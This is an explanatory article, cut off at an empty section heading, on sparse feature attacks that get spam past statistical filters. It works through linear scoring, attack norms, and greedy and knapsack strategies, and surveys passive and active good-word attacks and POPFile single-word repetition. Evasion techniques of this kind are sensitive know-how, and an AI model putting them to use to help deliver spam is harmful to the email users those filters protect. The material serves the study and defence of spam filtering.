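# Sparse feature attacks on spam classifiers

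## How a spam filter scores a message, and what it means to evade it

In a sparse feature attack on a spam classifier, a spammer gets unwanted email past the filter by changing only a few of the things the filter measures, while keeping the same sales pitch. Wang, Liu and Chawla (2014) named the attack in *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*, but spammers had used a version of it for years. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, described padding spam with words typical of ordinary email as one of the most common techniques. A few changes can be enough because of how a filter classifies email as spam or ham (legitimate email).

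### From message to features

A spam filter first turns a message into a list of numbers called features, each measuring one property of the message. In the simplest scheme, each feature stands for a word and is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) represented mail this way in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. They dropped words that occurred fewer than three times in their collection, added about 35 hand-picked phrases and some 20 other properties, such as the hour of arrival and the type of domain the sender used, and kept the 500 features that carried the most information about whether a message was junk. In a small test, their filter caught 94.3% of the junk with words alone and 98.3% with the added phrases and other properties.

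The number of features varies widely. Demontis, Russu and colleagues used 200 for their spam experiments in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017). Lowd and Meek, who had half a million labelled Hotmail messages to train on, used just under 290,000 features.

Some filters count how many times a word appears in a message, not just whether it appears. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) contrasts POPFile, which counts every repetition, with SpamBayes and DSPAM, which ignore repetition. An attacker can therefore greatly increase the value of a single feature in POPFile by repeating one word, and the attack in the article's title depends on this.

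Either way, the list leaves out much of the message, including word order. *Machine Learning Techniques in Spam Filtering* points out that extracting features usually loses information. If a spam message and a ham message produce the same list, no classifier working from that list can tell them apart, though a person reading them easily could. Evasion depends on this difference between what the filter measures and what the reader sees.

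### Weights and the score

A linear classifier attaches a fixed number, a weight, to each feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the features, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. If the score is above zero, the message goes to the spam folder, so positive weights count toward spam and negative weights toward ham.

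Suppose a hypothetical filter gives "winner" a weight of +2.0, "free" +1.2, "meeting" −1.5 and "attached" −0.8, and adds a constant of −1.0 to every score. A message containing only "winner" and "free" scores 2.0 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 2.2, so the filter marks it as spam. Adding "meeting" and "attached" anywhere in the message lowers the score to −0.1, so it reaches the inbox with the original pitch intact. Words like these, which are common in ham and rare in spam, are called good words.

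SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, relies on a linear classifier, as Demontis and colleagues note. SpamBayes instead combines its word scores through a statistical test, which *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes in detail, and neural filters compute far more complex functions. But most of the theory of sparse attacks starts with linear classifiers, which compute a plain weighted sum.

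### Where the weights come from

A training procedure derives the weights from messages that people have already sorted into spam and ham. Naive Bayes takes one word at a time. It compares how often the word turns up in spam with how often it turns up in ham, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. A word that occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of ham has a ratio of 10, so its presence contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. With the percentages swapped it contributes −2.3. By Bayes' theorem, the logarithm of the odds that a message is spam is then

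log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | ham)]

provided that, within spam and within ham, the words occur independently of one another. Real language breaks this assumption constantly ("credit" and "card" travel together), and the method works surprisingly well anyway. Lowd and Meek point out that the formula is just a set of weights and a threshold. If the filter also treats a word's absence as evidence, a missing word contributes ln(0.80/0.98), about −0.2, in the example above. The constant absorbs that amount, and the word's weight becomes the gap between presence and absence, about 2.5. Other variants do the bookkeeping differently; *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* compares five of them.

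Logistic regression, which Lowd and Meek call a maximum entropy model, uses the same sum but fits all the weights together. It treats the score as the log odds of spam and uses the weights that make the training labels most probable. When two words nearly always occur together, naive Bayes counts their evidence twice, while logistic regression can divide it between them. On the Hotmail data, with both filters set to block 10% of ham by mistake, logistic regression let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

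The logistic regression filter was more accurate, but its weights were also more extreme. Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter so that added features with a total weight of −1 would carry the median blocked spam message past the threshold. The most ham-like feature then had a weight of −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the logistic regression filter. If a spammer could find and add that one feature, it would supply more than half the weight needed to get the median blocked message past the logistic regression filter. The average negative weight was nearly the same in both filters (−0.024 and −0.023), but a spammer who wants to make few changes needs the features with the most extreme weights.

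The linear support vector machine, or SVM, does not use probabilities. It finds a boundary between spam and ham with a margin on both sides. Write y = +1 for a spam message and y = −1 for ham. The loss for a training message, called the hinge loss, is 0 if y × score is at least 1, and 1 − y × score otherwise. Messages well clear of the boundary on the correct side therefore do not affect the weights, which depend on messages near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. *Support vector machines for spam categorization* (1999), an early comparison with three other methods, reports that SVMs did best with yes/no features.

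### The price of lost ham

A filter makes a false positive when it blocks a legitimate message (ham) and a false negative when it lets a spam message through. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives.

Blocking legitimate mail is worse than letting spam through, because a user can delete an advertisement in a second but may never see a job offer sent to the spam folder. *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers* notes that a filter may be unacceptable if it loses even a small fraction of legitimate mail. Sahami and colleagues therefore blocked a message only when their filter gave it a probability above 99.9% of being junk.

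Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) showed in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* that if losing one ham message is λ times as bad as passing one spam message, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed λ to 1. The 99.9% rule corresponds to λ = 999. It subtracts ln 999, about 6.9, from the constant in the score, which cancels the evidence of three words that are each ten times more common in spam than in ham.

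They tested this on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With λ = 1, their filter caught 82.78% of the spam at its best setting. With λ = 999 it caught 63.05%, so more than a third of the spam got through even without an attack. Blocking a single ham message would then have made the filter worse than no filter, because that error counts as much as letting through 999 spam messages, and the collection had only 481. This comparison depends only on λ and the amount of spam, so it holds even though a linguistics list is hardly a typical inbox.

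This caution helps spammers even where the filter still works. Raising the threshold reduces the amount by which a blocked message exceeds it, so the spammer has less of the score to remove. If the owner of the invented four-word filter lowers the constant from −1.0 to −2.0 to be more careful, the spam message scores 1.2 instead of 2.2, and adding "meeting" alone brings it down to −0.3. Lowd and Meek saw the same effect in a brief side experiment, where filters set to block 5% of ham were more vulnerable to added words than filters set to block 10%. Both rates seem high (they attributed some of the errors to users mislabelling their mail), and a filter set to block less ham would presumably be more vulnerable still.

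### Measuring a change

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies evasion as an attack that happens after training, in which the attacker alters the message but not the filter. Poisoning happens during training and corrupts the filter itself. For example, Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of the messages it was trained on.

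Comparing evasion attacks requires a measure of how much the attacker changed the message. Subtracting the old list of features from the new one gives the change in each feature. For four word counts, the result might be (3, 0, −4, 0), meaning the attacker added three occurrences of one word and removed four of another. There are four common ways to measure the size of such a list.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (3, 0, −4, 0) |
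|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many entries are not zero | 2 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute values | 7 |
| ℓ2 | the Euclidean length, √(9 + 16) | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest absolute value | 4 |

(Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling a change leaves it the same, but the name has stuck.)

With yes/no features, every entry of the change is 1, 0 or −1, so ℓ0 and ℓ1 both equal the number of words the attacker added or removed. The two can differ widely when the features are word counts. For example, inserting one new word a hundred times is a change of size 1 in ℓ0 and 100 in ℓ1.

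The same norms also apply to a classifier's weights. A regulariser is a penalty on the size of the weights, which training adds to the cost of the errors. A large weight is then worthwhile only if it removes enough errors to pay for itself. Different norms lead to different patterns of weights. Suppose that two words nearly always occur in the same messages, and that the filter needs a combined weight of 4 from them:

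- An ℓ1 penalty comes to 4 however the filter divides the weight. If one word is a slightly better guide than the other, it can take the whole weight and leave the other at zero. Across thousands of features, ℓ1 sets many weights to exactly zero.
- A squared ℓ2 penalty, which the standard SVM uses, comes to 16 for the split (4, 0) and to 8 for (2, 2). It favours sharing and does not push weights to exactly zero.
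- An ℓ∞ penalty depends only on the largest weight, so it comes to 4 for (4, 0) and to 2 for (2, 2). Demontis and colleagues observe that strong ℓ∞ regularisation tends to make all the weights equal in absolute value.

The strength of the penalty matters as well as its form. Lowd and Meek trained their logistic regression filter with a zero-mean Gaussian prior on the weights, which is equivalent to a squared ℓ2 penalty. When they cut the prior's variance to a tenth to shrink the weights, their attacks had to add 60% to 100% more words, though the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

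### Sparse and dense attacks

A sparse attack changes few features, possibly by a large amount each, while a dense attack makes small changes to many or all of them. Demontis and colleagues model sparse attacks by limiting the ℓ1 norm of the change and dense attacks by limiting its ℓ2 norm. In their image examples, a dense attack slightly blurs the whole picture, while a sparse attack leaves scattered wrong pixels that look like grains of salt and pepper.

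An attacker altering an image may well prefer to change every pixel slightly rather than change a few pixels a lot. A spam filter that records only whether each word is present doesn't allow such slight changes, because a word is either in the email or not. And a spammer who changed most of the words would be sending a different message.

The standard model of the spammer, as Wang, Liu and Chawla describe it, nonetheless assumed that an adversary could change every feature at will and incurred a penalty proportional to the size of the attack. They objected that the message must evade the filter and still look like spam to its reader, because the reader is the customer and has to recognise the offer in order to buy. The spammer therefore has reason to make few changes. The objection applies mainly to game-theoretic models of spammer and filter, since Lowd and Meek had already measured attacks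 by the number of words added nine years earlier.

*Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the work, instead says that the spam has to "remain effective", which is not quite the same requirement. A message with a paragraph of irrelevant words at the bottom may look strange and still sell, while one wrong character in the web address stops a message from selling anything even though it looks untouched. The number of changed features is only an indirect measure of both requirements.

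## The attacker's objective and why it leads to few changes

Predicting what a sensible spammer will do requires a rule for weighing a lower spam score against damage to the sales pitch. Researchers have written that rule in three ways, which are closely related on a linear filter but do not always lead to the same changes.

### A spammer who counts the cost

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave the first formal statement of the problem in *Adversarial Classification*, and they knew of no earlier systematic treatment. In their model, the spammer gains utility for each spam message that reaches the inbox and loses utility for each change made to it. In their experiments, the gain was 20, and a blocked message earned nothing. When the filter would block a message, the spammer looks for the set of changes that would get it classified as ham with the smallest loss of utility, and makes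 them only if that loss is less than the gain. Otherwise the spammer sends the message unchanged.

Against a naive Bayes filter, each possible change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer and lowers the message's score by a known amount. The spammer wants the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the score down to the threshold or below.

Dalvi and colleagues tested three scenarios. In the first, the spammer could only add words, and each added word reduced the payoff by one unit. In the second, each added character reduced it by 0.1 units instead. In the third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from the WordNet database, and each replacement reduced the payoff by one unit. The payoff of 20 therefore allowed 20 added words in the first scenario, 200 added characters in the second, and 20 replacements in the third.

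They ran the attacks on the 481 spam messages of the linguistics-list collection that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set at ten times the penalty for passing spam, their filter missed 94 messages before any attack. It missed 408 when the spammer swapped synonyms, 477 when the spammer's changes were counted by the character, and all 481 when the spammer could add 20 words of any length.

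These results assume complete information, meaning that the spammer knows every weight in the filter and each side knows the other's costs and payoffs. Dalvi and colleagues admit that this is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption unrealistic, and their attacker has to learn about the filter by sending it test messages. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) points out that full knowledge is still useful as a worst case. A spammer who must guess the weights can do no better with the same 20 words than one who knows them.

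### Three forms of the objective

Write x₀ for the features of the original spam, x for those of the altered version, g(x) for the score, and d(x, x₀) for the size of the change in whichever norm suits the case. One form of the objective gives the attacker a fixed budget, d_max:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) uses this form, as do Demontis and colleagues. In spam filtering, the budget might be the number of words a spammer can alter before the message loses its meaning. The attacker pushes the score as low as the budget allows, rather than stopping just below the threshold. Biggio and colleagues argue that a message that only just passes is easy to stop, because a slight change to the threshold would block it.

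Lowd and Meek turn the problem round. Their attacker has to get the message classified as ham and looks for the cheapest way to do it:

minimise a(x) subject to the filter classifying x as ham, with a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ (x₀ in the budget form) is the email that would make the best sales pitch if there were no filter, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The costs can differ between words, and Lowd and Meek expect that removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. They also consider a uniform cost, in which every aᵢ is 1 and a(x) is the ℓ1 norm of the change. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, calls attacks of this kind least-cost attacks.

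In the remaining form, the attacker maximises the gain from evasion minus a penalty for the changes. Dalvi and colleagues use a version in which the whole gain arrives at once, when the message gets through. A smoother version rewards every reduction in the score, including one that leaves the message blocked:

minimise g(x) + c · d(x, x₀)

where c is the price of one unit of change. Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, lists such a weighted sum as a variation on the budget form. The smooth version can stop halfway. If c is too high, the attacker makes one or two changes, finds the next one too expensive, and ends up with a message that the filter still blocks. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives the same warning about penalty methods in general, which may return a solution that does not meet the original constraint. The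 all-or-nothing payoff avoids this, because a spammer who cannot afford to finish the job never starts it.

All these forms describe one trade-off. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) presents evasion as having two goals, a wrong classification and a small change, and the attacker can improve one only by worsening the other. A curve can show this trade-off by giving the lowest score the attacker can reach with each budget. The budget form corresponds to the point on this curve at d_max. The least-cost form corresponds to the point where the curve first reaches zero. The smooth penalty corresponds to a point beyond which further change would lower the score by less than it adds to the penalty.

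The form of the objective affects how strongly one can claim that spammers make few changes. A least-cost attacker stops as soon as the message passes, so the number of changes is a result of the model. An attacker with a budget keeps making useful changes until the budget runs out or none are left, so the changes are few only if the modeller set a small budget. *Wild Patterns* nonetheless favours the budget form for testing a classifier's security, and calls it a misconception that attacks should make the smallest possible change. A real spammer is probably somewhere in between, because a spammer unsure of the exact weights would want a margin of safety, but each extra word must help enough to justify adding it.

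### One feature or all of them

How the attacker spreads a change over the features depends on the norm, and for a linear filter one can work out the best attack by hand. Suppose for now that every feature can move up or down by any amount. Changing feature i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. A sensible attacker lowers features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, so the score drops by Σ |wᵢ||δᵢ|. The filter lets the message through when the score reaches zero, so this drop must equal the original score g(x₀).

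If the attacker measures the change by its ℓ1 norm, its size is Σ |δᵢ|. Changing feature i by one unit can lower the score by |wᵢ|. The smallest change that brings the score to zero therefore alters only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and its size is g(x₀) / max |wᵢ|. Using features with smaller absolute weights would require a larger total change.

Under the ℓ2 norm, the cost is the square root of Σ δᵢ². A change of 2 adds four times as much to the sum of squares as a change of 1, so large changes to single features are expensive and it pays to spread them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality tells the attacker how: the drop in the score is at most ‖w‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that limit only when the changes are proportional to the weights. The best attack is therefore

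δᵢ = −g(x₀) · wᵢ / Σ wⱼ²

and costs g(x₀) / ‖w‖₂.

The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any single feature. Changing the other features by the same amount doesn't increase the norm, so the attacker changes them all, each by g(x₀) / Σ |wⱼ|.

For example, a filter with two features and weights w = (4, 3) might give a message a score of 6. The ℓ1 attacker lowers the first feature by 6/4 = 1.5 and does not change the second. For the ℓ2 attacker, Σ wⱼ² = 16 + 9 = 25, so it lowers the features by 6 × 4/25 = 0.96 and 6 × 3/25 = 0.72. The ℓ∞ attacker lowers both features by 6/7, or about 0.86. All three attacks bring the score to exactly zero.

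| Norm the attacker minimises | Change | Features changed | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (−1.5, 0) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.96, −0.72) | 2 | 1.68 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.86, −0.86) | 2 | 1.71 | 1.21 | 0.86 |

The difference hardly matters with two features. With just under 290,000 features, as in the Hotmail filters, the ℓ1 attacker would still change one, while the ℓ2 attacker would change every feature with a nonzero weight.

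The same reasoning solves the budget form. With a budget of 1, the ℓ1 attacker can lower the score from 6 to 2, the ℓ2 attacker to 1 and the ℓ∞ attacker to −1. A budget of 1 allows much more change in ℓ∞ than in ℓ1, so the lower score does not make the ℓ∞ attacker stronger in any useful sense.

An attacker who minimises the number of changed features, the ℓ0 norm, also needs to change only one here. Lowering the first feature by 1.5 and lowering the second by 2 are equally good for this attacker, but the first change is smaller in the ℓ1 norm. If both weights were 4, an attacker minimising the ℓ1 norm could do equally well by changing either feature or splitting the change between them. Minimising the ℓ1 norm requires a sparse attack only when one weight is larger in magnitude than the others, which is why there is interest in defences that make the weights even.

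Lowd and Meek show that under their weighted cost, where a unit of change can cost more on some features than on others, the attacker should still change only one feature. The best choice is the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ, because changing any other would cost more for the same benefit. Suppose that in the filter with weights (4, 3), a unit of change costs 2 on the first feature and 1 on the second. The ratios are then 2 and 3, so the attacker lowers the second feature by 2 at a cost of 2. Lowering the first by 1.5 would have the same effect but cost 3.

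### Words that are present or absent

A spammer can't lower a yes/no feature by 1.5. Each such feature can move only once, so one change is often not enough.

An invented filter has these weights: "pills" +2.0, "free" +1.5, "offer" +1.0, "click" +0.8, "meeting" −1.2 and "thesis" −1.6, with a constant of −0.5. A spam message containing the first four words scores 5.3 − 0.5 = 4.8. The spammer can remove any of those four words or add either of the other two, and each change lowers the score by the absolute value of that word's weight. If the changes are otherwise equal, the spammer should start with the one that lowers the score most and work down.

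| Changes allowed | Change added | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4.8 |
| 1 | remove "pills" | 2.8 |
| 2 | add "thesis" | 1.2 |
| 3 | remove "free" | −0.3 |
| 4 | add "meeting" | −1.5 |
| 5 | remove "offer" | −2.5 |
| 6 | remove "click" | −3.3 |

Three changes are enough to get the message through. Two are not, because the two most effective ones lower the score by only 3.6.

The table shows the trade-off curve for this message, and the form of the objective determines which row the spammer ends on. A spammer limited to four changes reaches a score of −1.5. One who gets through with as few changes as possible stops after three, at −0.3. Under the smooth penalty, a spammer makes every change that lowers the score by more than the penalty for that change. At a penalty of 1.3 per change, that means the same three changes. At 1.8, the spammer only removes "pills", and the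 message stays blocked at 2.8. With the all-or-nothing payoff of Dalvi and colleagues and a penalty of 1 per change, the spammer makes three changes if getting through is worth more than 3, and none if it is worth less.

The score must fall by 4.8, and no single change lowers it by more than 2.0, so the spammer needs at least three changes (4.8/2.0 = 2.4, rounded up). Dalvi and colleagues use a similar calculation to rule out hopeless messages. If spending the whole payoff at the best available ratio of score reduction to cost would not lower the score enough, the spammer can stop searching. A few changes are therefore enough when the message's score is not far above the threshold and some weights are large, but the objective guarantees neither condition.

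The number of changes needed varied widely on real filters. Lowd and Meek attacked naive Bayes and logistic regression filters that they had trained on Hotmail messages. The attacker could use 23,000 English words, and every change counted equally. The median successful attack made 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against logistic regression, whose weights are more extreme. The attacker did not know the weights, so the attacks were not quite optimal, but more than half came within 17% of the minimum number of changes and none exceeded it by more than 50%. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker could not get started, 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for logistic regression. The hardest message for naive Bayes took 723 changes, so even an optimal attack would have needed more than 480, which is hardly worth the effort for one message.

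### When ℓ1 is a poor substitute for counting

Demontis and colleagues use the ℓ1 norm in place of the number of changed features (the ℓ0 norm). The ℓ1 norm is easier to work with because it is convex and ℓ0 is not, and on yes/no features the two are equal. If each feature can instead take any value between 0 and 1, the attack with the smallest ℓ1 norm on the invented filter removes "pills", adds "thesis" and removes 80% of "free". This comes to 2.8 changes, which rounds up to 3, the correct answer for yes/no features.

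The two measures can disagree when features take more than two values and have limits. Suppose that in the earlier example, with weights (4, 3) and a score of 6, the first feature can fall by at most 1. The ℓ1 attacker lowers the first feature by 1, which reduces the score to 2, and then lowers the second by 2/3. This attack has an ℓ1 size of about 1.67 and changes two features. An attacker who wanted to change as few features as possible would lower only the second, by 2, for an ℓ1 size of 2 and one changed feature.

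Unequal penalties for changes have a similar effect. Suppose that "pills" is what the spammer sells, so removing the word carries a penalty of 5, while every other change carries a penalty of 1. Every successful attack with three changes has to remove "pills", because the three best alternatives lower the score by only 4.3. The lowest total penalty for such an attack is 7. If the spammer instead adds "thesis" and "meeting" and removes "free" and "offer", the score falls to −0.5 with a total penalty of 4. This attack makes more changes than necessary, but its total penalty is lower and the message still names the product.

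In a second experiment, Demontis and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious PDF files whose features count certain keywords. An attacker can easily insert keywords but cannot remove them without risking damage to the file, so in practice these counts can only go up. Without a limit on the counts, the best strategy is to insert a single keyword as many times as possible, which changes only one feature but is a very large change in ℓ1. Demontis and colleagues capped each count at the highest value seen in the training data. An attacker who reaches the cap for one keyword has to move on to another, so the number of features that change depends partly on where the experimenter sets the cap.

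Forbidding the removal of words can also make evasion impossible. If the spammer in the invented example could only add words, adding both "meeting" and "thesis" would lower the score from 4.8 to 2.0, and the message would still be blocked however many changes were allowed. A real filter has far more ham words, so attacks that only add words can work very well. The spammer faces the same kind of limit when removing certain words would lose the sale.

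Vorobeychik describes the norms usually used as cost functions as highly stylised. He says it is widely understood that they miss constraints real attackers face, such as keeping a malicious payload working. He also suggests that different fields settled on different norms largely out of habit, without any principled analysis of the threat. For yes/no word features, ℓ1 has a better justification than habit, but weighting all words equally is harder to defend, because a spammer can give up the word "click" more easily than the product's name.

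### When the biggest change first is the wrong choice

Working down from the largest change is a greedy method, which makes the most helpful change at each step and never revises earlier ones. According to *Wild Patterns*, the earliest attacks on linear spam filters worked this way. They changed the words with the highest absolute weights first, to limit the number of altered words and keep the message readable. Lowd and Meek also used a greedy method to compute their true minimum.

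For a linear filter with independent yes/no features and equal prices, the greedy method is exact. Each change lowers the score by a fixed amount, whatever else the spammer has done. No set of k changes can therefore lower the score by more than the k largest changes do, and if those are not enough, no other k will be. (The weights have to belong to changes that are still available. A ham word already in the message can't be added again.)

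Greedy selection can fail when some changes are penalized more than others. Suppose a message scores 2.0 and the spammer wants to add as few letters as possible, choosing from "thesis" (−1.6, six letters), "conference" (−2.1, ten letters) and "meeting" (−1.2, seven letters). "Thesis" lowers the score most per letter, so a greedy spammer adds it first, which brings the score to 0.4. The spammer then adds "conference", which has the next largest reduction per letter, and the message gets through with 16 added letters, although "conference" alone would have been enough with ten.

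This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items of different sizes and values to make the best use of limited space. Dalvi and colleagues point out that the spammer's general problem is therefore NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. To get around this, they round the effect of each change to a whole number of small units. A program then goes through the features one at a time. For each possible drop in the score, it finds whether the total cost is lower if it leaves the current feature alone or if it changes that feature and gets the rest of the drop from earlier ones. It stores each answer for reuse. The result is approximate, but using smaller units can make it as precise as needed. Finding the best attack took about 500 milliseconds per email when a word's cost depended on its number of characters, and less than 5 when every word had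 the same cost and the greedy method sufficed.

When features depend on one another, a greedy spammer can make more changes than necessary, even if all changes count equally. For example, a filter might have a feature that is 1 only when "thesis" and "supervisor" both occur, with a weight of −3.0, and no weight on either word alone. It also gives "meeting" −1.0, "agenda" −0.9 and "minutes" −0.8. If a message scores 2.5, the greedy spammer sees no benefit in adding "thesis" or "supervisor" alone, so adds the other three words and lowers the score to −0.2. Adding the pair would have lowered it to −0.5 with two changes. This filter is still linear in its features, but the spammer can't switch them one at a time.

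The gradient of a filter's score gives the effect of a small change to each feature. For a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every message. For a nonlinear filter such as a neural network, it varies from message to message, and each change can alter the effect of the next. Biggio and colleagues follow the gradient downhill in small steps and warn that the search can get stuck in a flat region where the filter still blocks the message. To reduce this risk, they add a term that pulls the attack towards known legitimate examples. The search then takes a less direct route, so the attacker may have to make more changes to reach the same score.

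No formula like g(x₀) / max |wᵢ| gives the smallest change for general models. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that attackers have to search for it step by step, and that the size of the change they find is only an upper limit on the true minimum. When Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of such attacks on image classifiers, very few consistently did better than the rest, and different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. So if an attack gets past a neural filter by changing ten words, a better search might find a way to do it with fewer.

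## Finding the features to change without seeing the filter

The calculations so far treated the filter's weights as known, but a real spammer can't read them. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two kinds of attack that don't need them, which he first presented at a conference in 2004. In a passive attack, the spammer adds words without learning how the filter responded. In an active attack, the spammer finds out which messages got through and uses that to choose better words.

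### Guessing from public text

The crudest passive attack adds random words. When Graham-Cumming tried it on POPFile with a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tested whether adding common words gets spam past filters better than adding random ones. They took one short spam message that both their filters caught and added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 versions at each length. The words came either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words with the spammy-looking ones removed. SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, ham and "unsure", classified 943 of the versions with 100 common words as ham, but none of those with 100 dictionary words. Even with 400 dictionary words, it classified only 858 as ham. The other filter, CRM114, blocked every version, and the common words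 raised its median spam score.

Graham-Cumming summarizes this experiment by saying that 50 common words got the spam past SpamBayes. With 50 words, SpamBayes put 984 of the 1,000 versions in "unsure" and none in ham, so his claim depends on what a user does with unsure mail. He also reports a criticism that the test messages had very little header information, which most filters of this kind use heavily. The experiment used only one spam message, and its two filters disagreed, so it is stronger evidence that common words work better than random ones against SpamBayes than it is for any particular number of words a spammer needs.

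Lowd and Meek's good word study made a broader comparison, using naive Bayes and logistic regression filters. They scaled the word weights so that a total of −1 gets the median blocked message through. A spammer therefore needs about 100 words from a list whose words typically weigh −0.01.

Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam on average, because the words' average weight was positive in both filters. Spammers had been padding their messages with random words for so long that such words had become a sign of spam. Lowd and Meek then tried the most frequent words in four collections of ordinary English. Finally, they ranked the words in each collection by how much more frequent they were there than in a public archive of recent spam. The table shows how many words were needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

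| Source of the words | Frequent words: naive Bayes | Frequent words: logistic regression | Frequent relative to spam: naive Bayes | Frequent relative to spam: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news, 1987 | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| USENET postings, 1992 | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

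These numbers are extrapolated from the typical weight of a word on each list, and some exceed the length of the list. Even so, comparing frequent words with spam clearly reduces how many a spammer would have to add to a message, from about a thousand to between 112 and 735. The comparison works so well on naive Bayes because naive Bayes computes its weights in nearly the same way. A spammer with public text and an archive of spam can therefore build a rough copy of the filter without sending it any messages.

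The copy is less reliable for choosing which features to change against logistic regression, which fits all its weights together. Of the four lists, the Reuters list worked best against naive Bayes and worst against logistic regression, while the USENET list worked worst against naive Bayes and best against logistic regression, even though both filters were trained on the same mail.

Even 112 words is a lot to add to a short advertisement. It is sparse only by comparison with the filter's 290,000 features.

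### One word, a thousand times

A passive attack can succeed with a single feature if the filter lets that feature's value grow without limit. POPFile did, because it counted every repetition of a word. In the 2006 Virus Bulletin article, Olivier Guillion and Graham-Cumming took a real spam message that POPFile had blocked and added one very common English word 1,000 times. POPFile then classified the message as ham with near certainty.

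The word was almost neutral. POPFile gave it a probability of 0.536 for ham and 0.464 for spam, so one occurrence contributes ln(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14, towards ham. A thousand occurrences contribute about 143. The original message had odds of roughly 5,800 to 1 in favour of spam, or 8.7 on the same logarithmic scale, so by this arithmetic about 61 repetitions would have been enough to outweigh them. The full attack has an ℓ0 norm of 1 and an ℓ1 norm of 1,000.

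The spammer only needs to pick a word that leans even slightly towards ham, which doesn't require detailed knowledge of the user's filter. Guillion and Graham-Cumming looked at the word databases of several long-time POPFile users and found that between 50% and 80% of the most common English words leaned towards ham. They concluded that a spammer choosing one of these common words at random would get through 50% to 80% of the time, whereas users normally reported that POPFile missed less than 1% of spam. They estimated this from the databases and did not measure delivery on that scale. The weakness was also easy to fix, and they suggested capping the number of times one message can count the same word, ignoring more of the common words, or ignoring words whose probability is close to 0.5.

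### Learning from the filter's answers

An active attacker needs a way to see which messages the filter blocks, such as an account the filter protects. Sending spam with a few random words added and checking what arrives works poorly, because the attacker learns almost nothing if the filter blocks every message.

Lowd and Meek first found a message close to the filter's threshold. They started with a legitimate message and turned it into a spam message one word at a time until the filter blocked it. The last two versions differ by one word and lie on either side of the threshold. If adding a candidate word to the version that the filter only just blocks lets it pass, the word is good.

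This method finds good words but does not rank them. To rank them, Lowd and Meek added a spammy word to the message, so that only good words strong enough to outweigh it would still get the message through. Repeating this with different spammy words narrows the list to the strongest good words but takes many more test messages. They ran each method 100 times against each filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The next table compares the results with those of the best passive lists, again for getting half of the blocked spam through.

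| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test messages | Logistic regression: words | Logistic regression: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, any good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Naive Bayes was easier to evade than logistic regression when the spammer had no feedback from the filter. Feedback reversed this and made logistic regression much easier to evade, with nine words being enough. Logistic regression has larger extreme weights, but a spammer guessing from public text mostly misses them. A few large weights therefore make a filter fragile only if the attacker can find them.

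The number of test messages also has to be reasonable for the amount of spam they help deliver. Lowd and Meek estimated that 100,000 would be reasonable for a spammer with 10 million emails to deliver, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The method that needs fewer test messages seems better for most spammers, because reducing the number of words from 20 to nine against logistic regression took about 65,000 more test messages.

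### What makes a filter learnable

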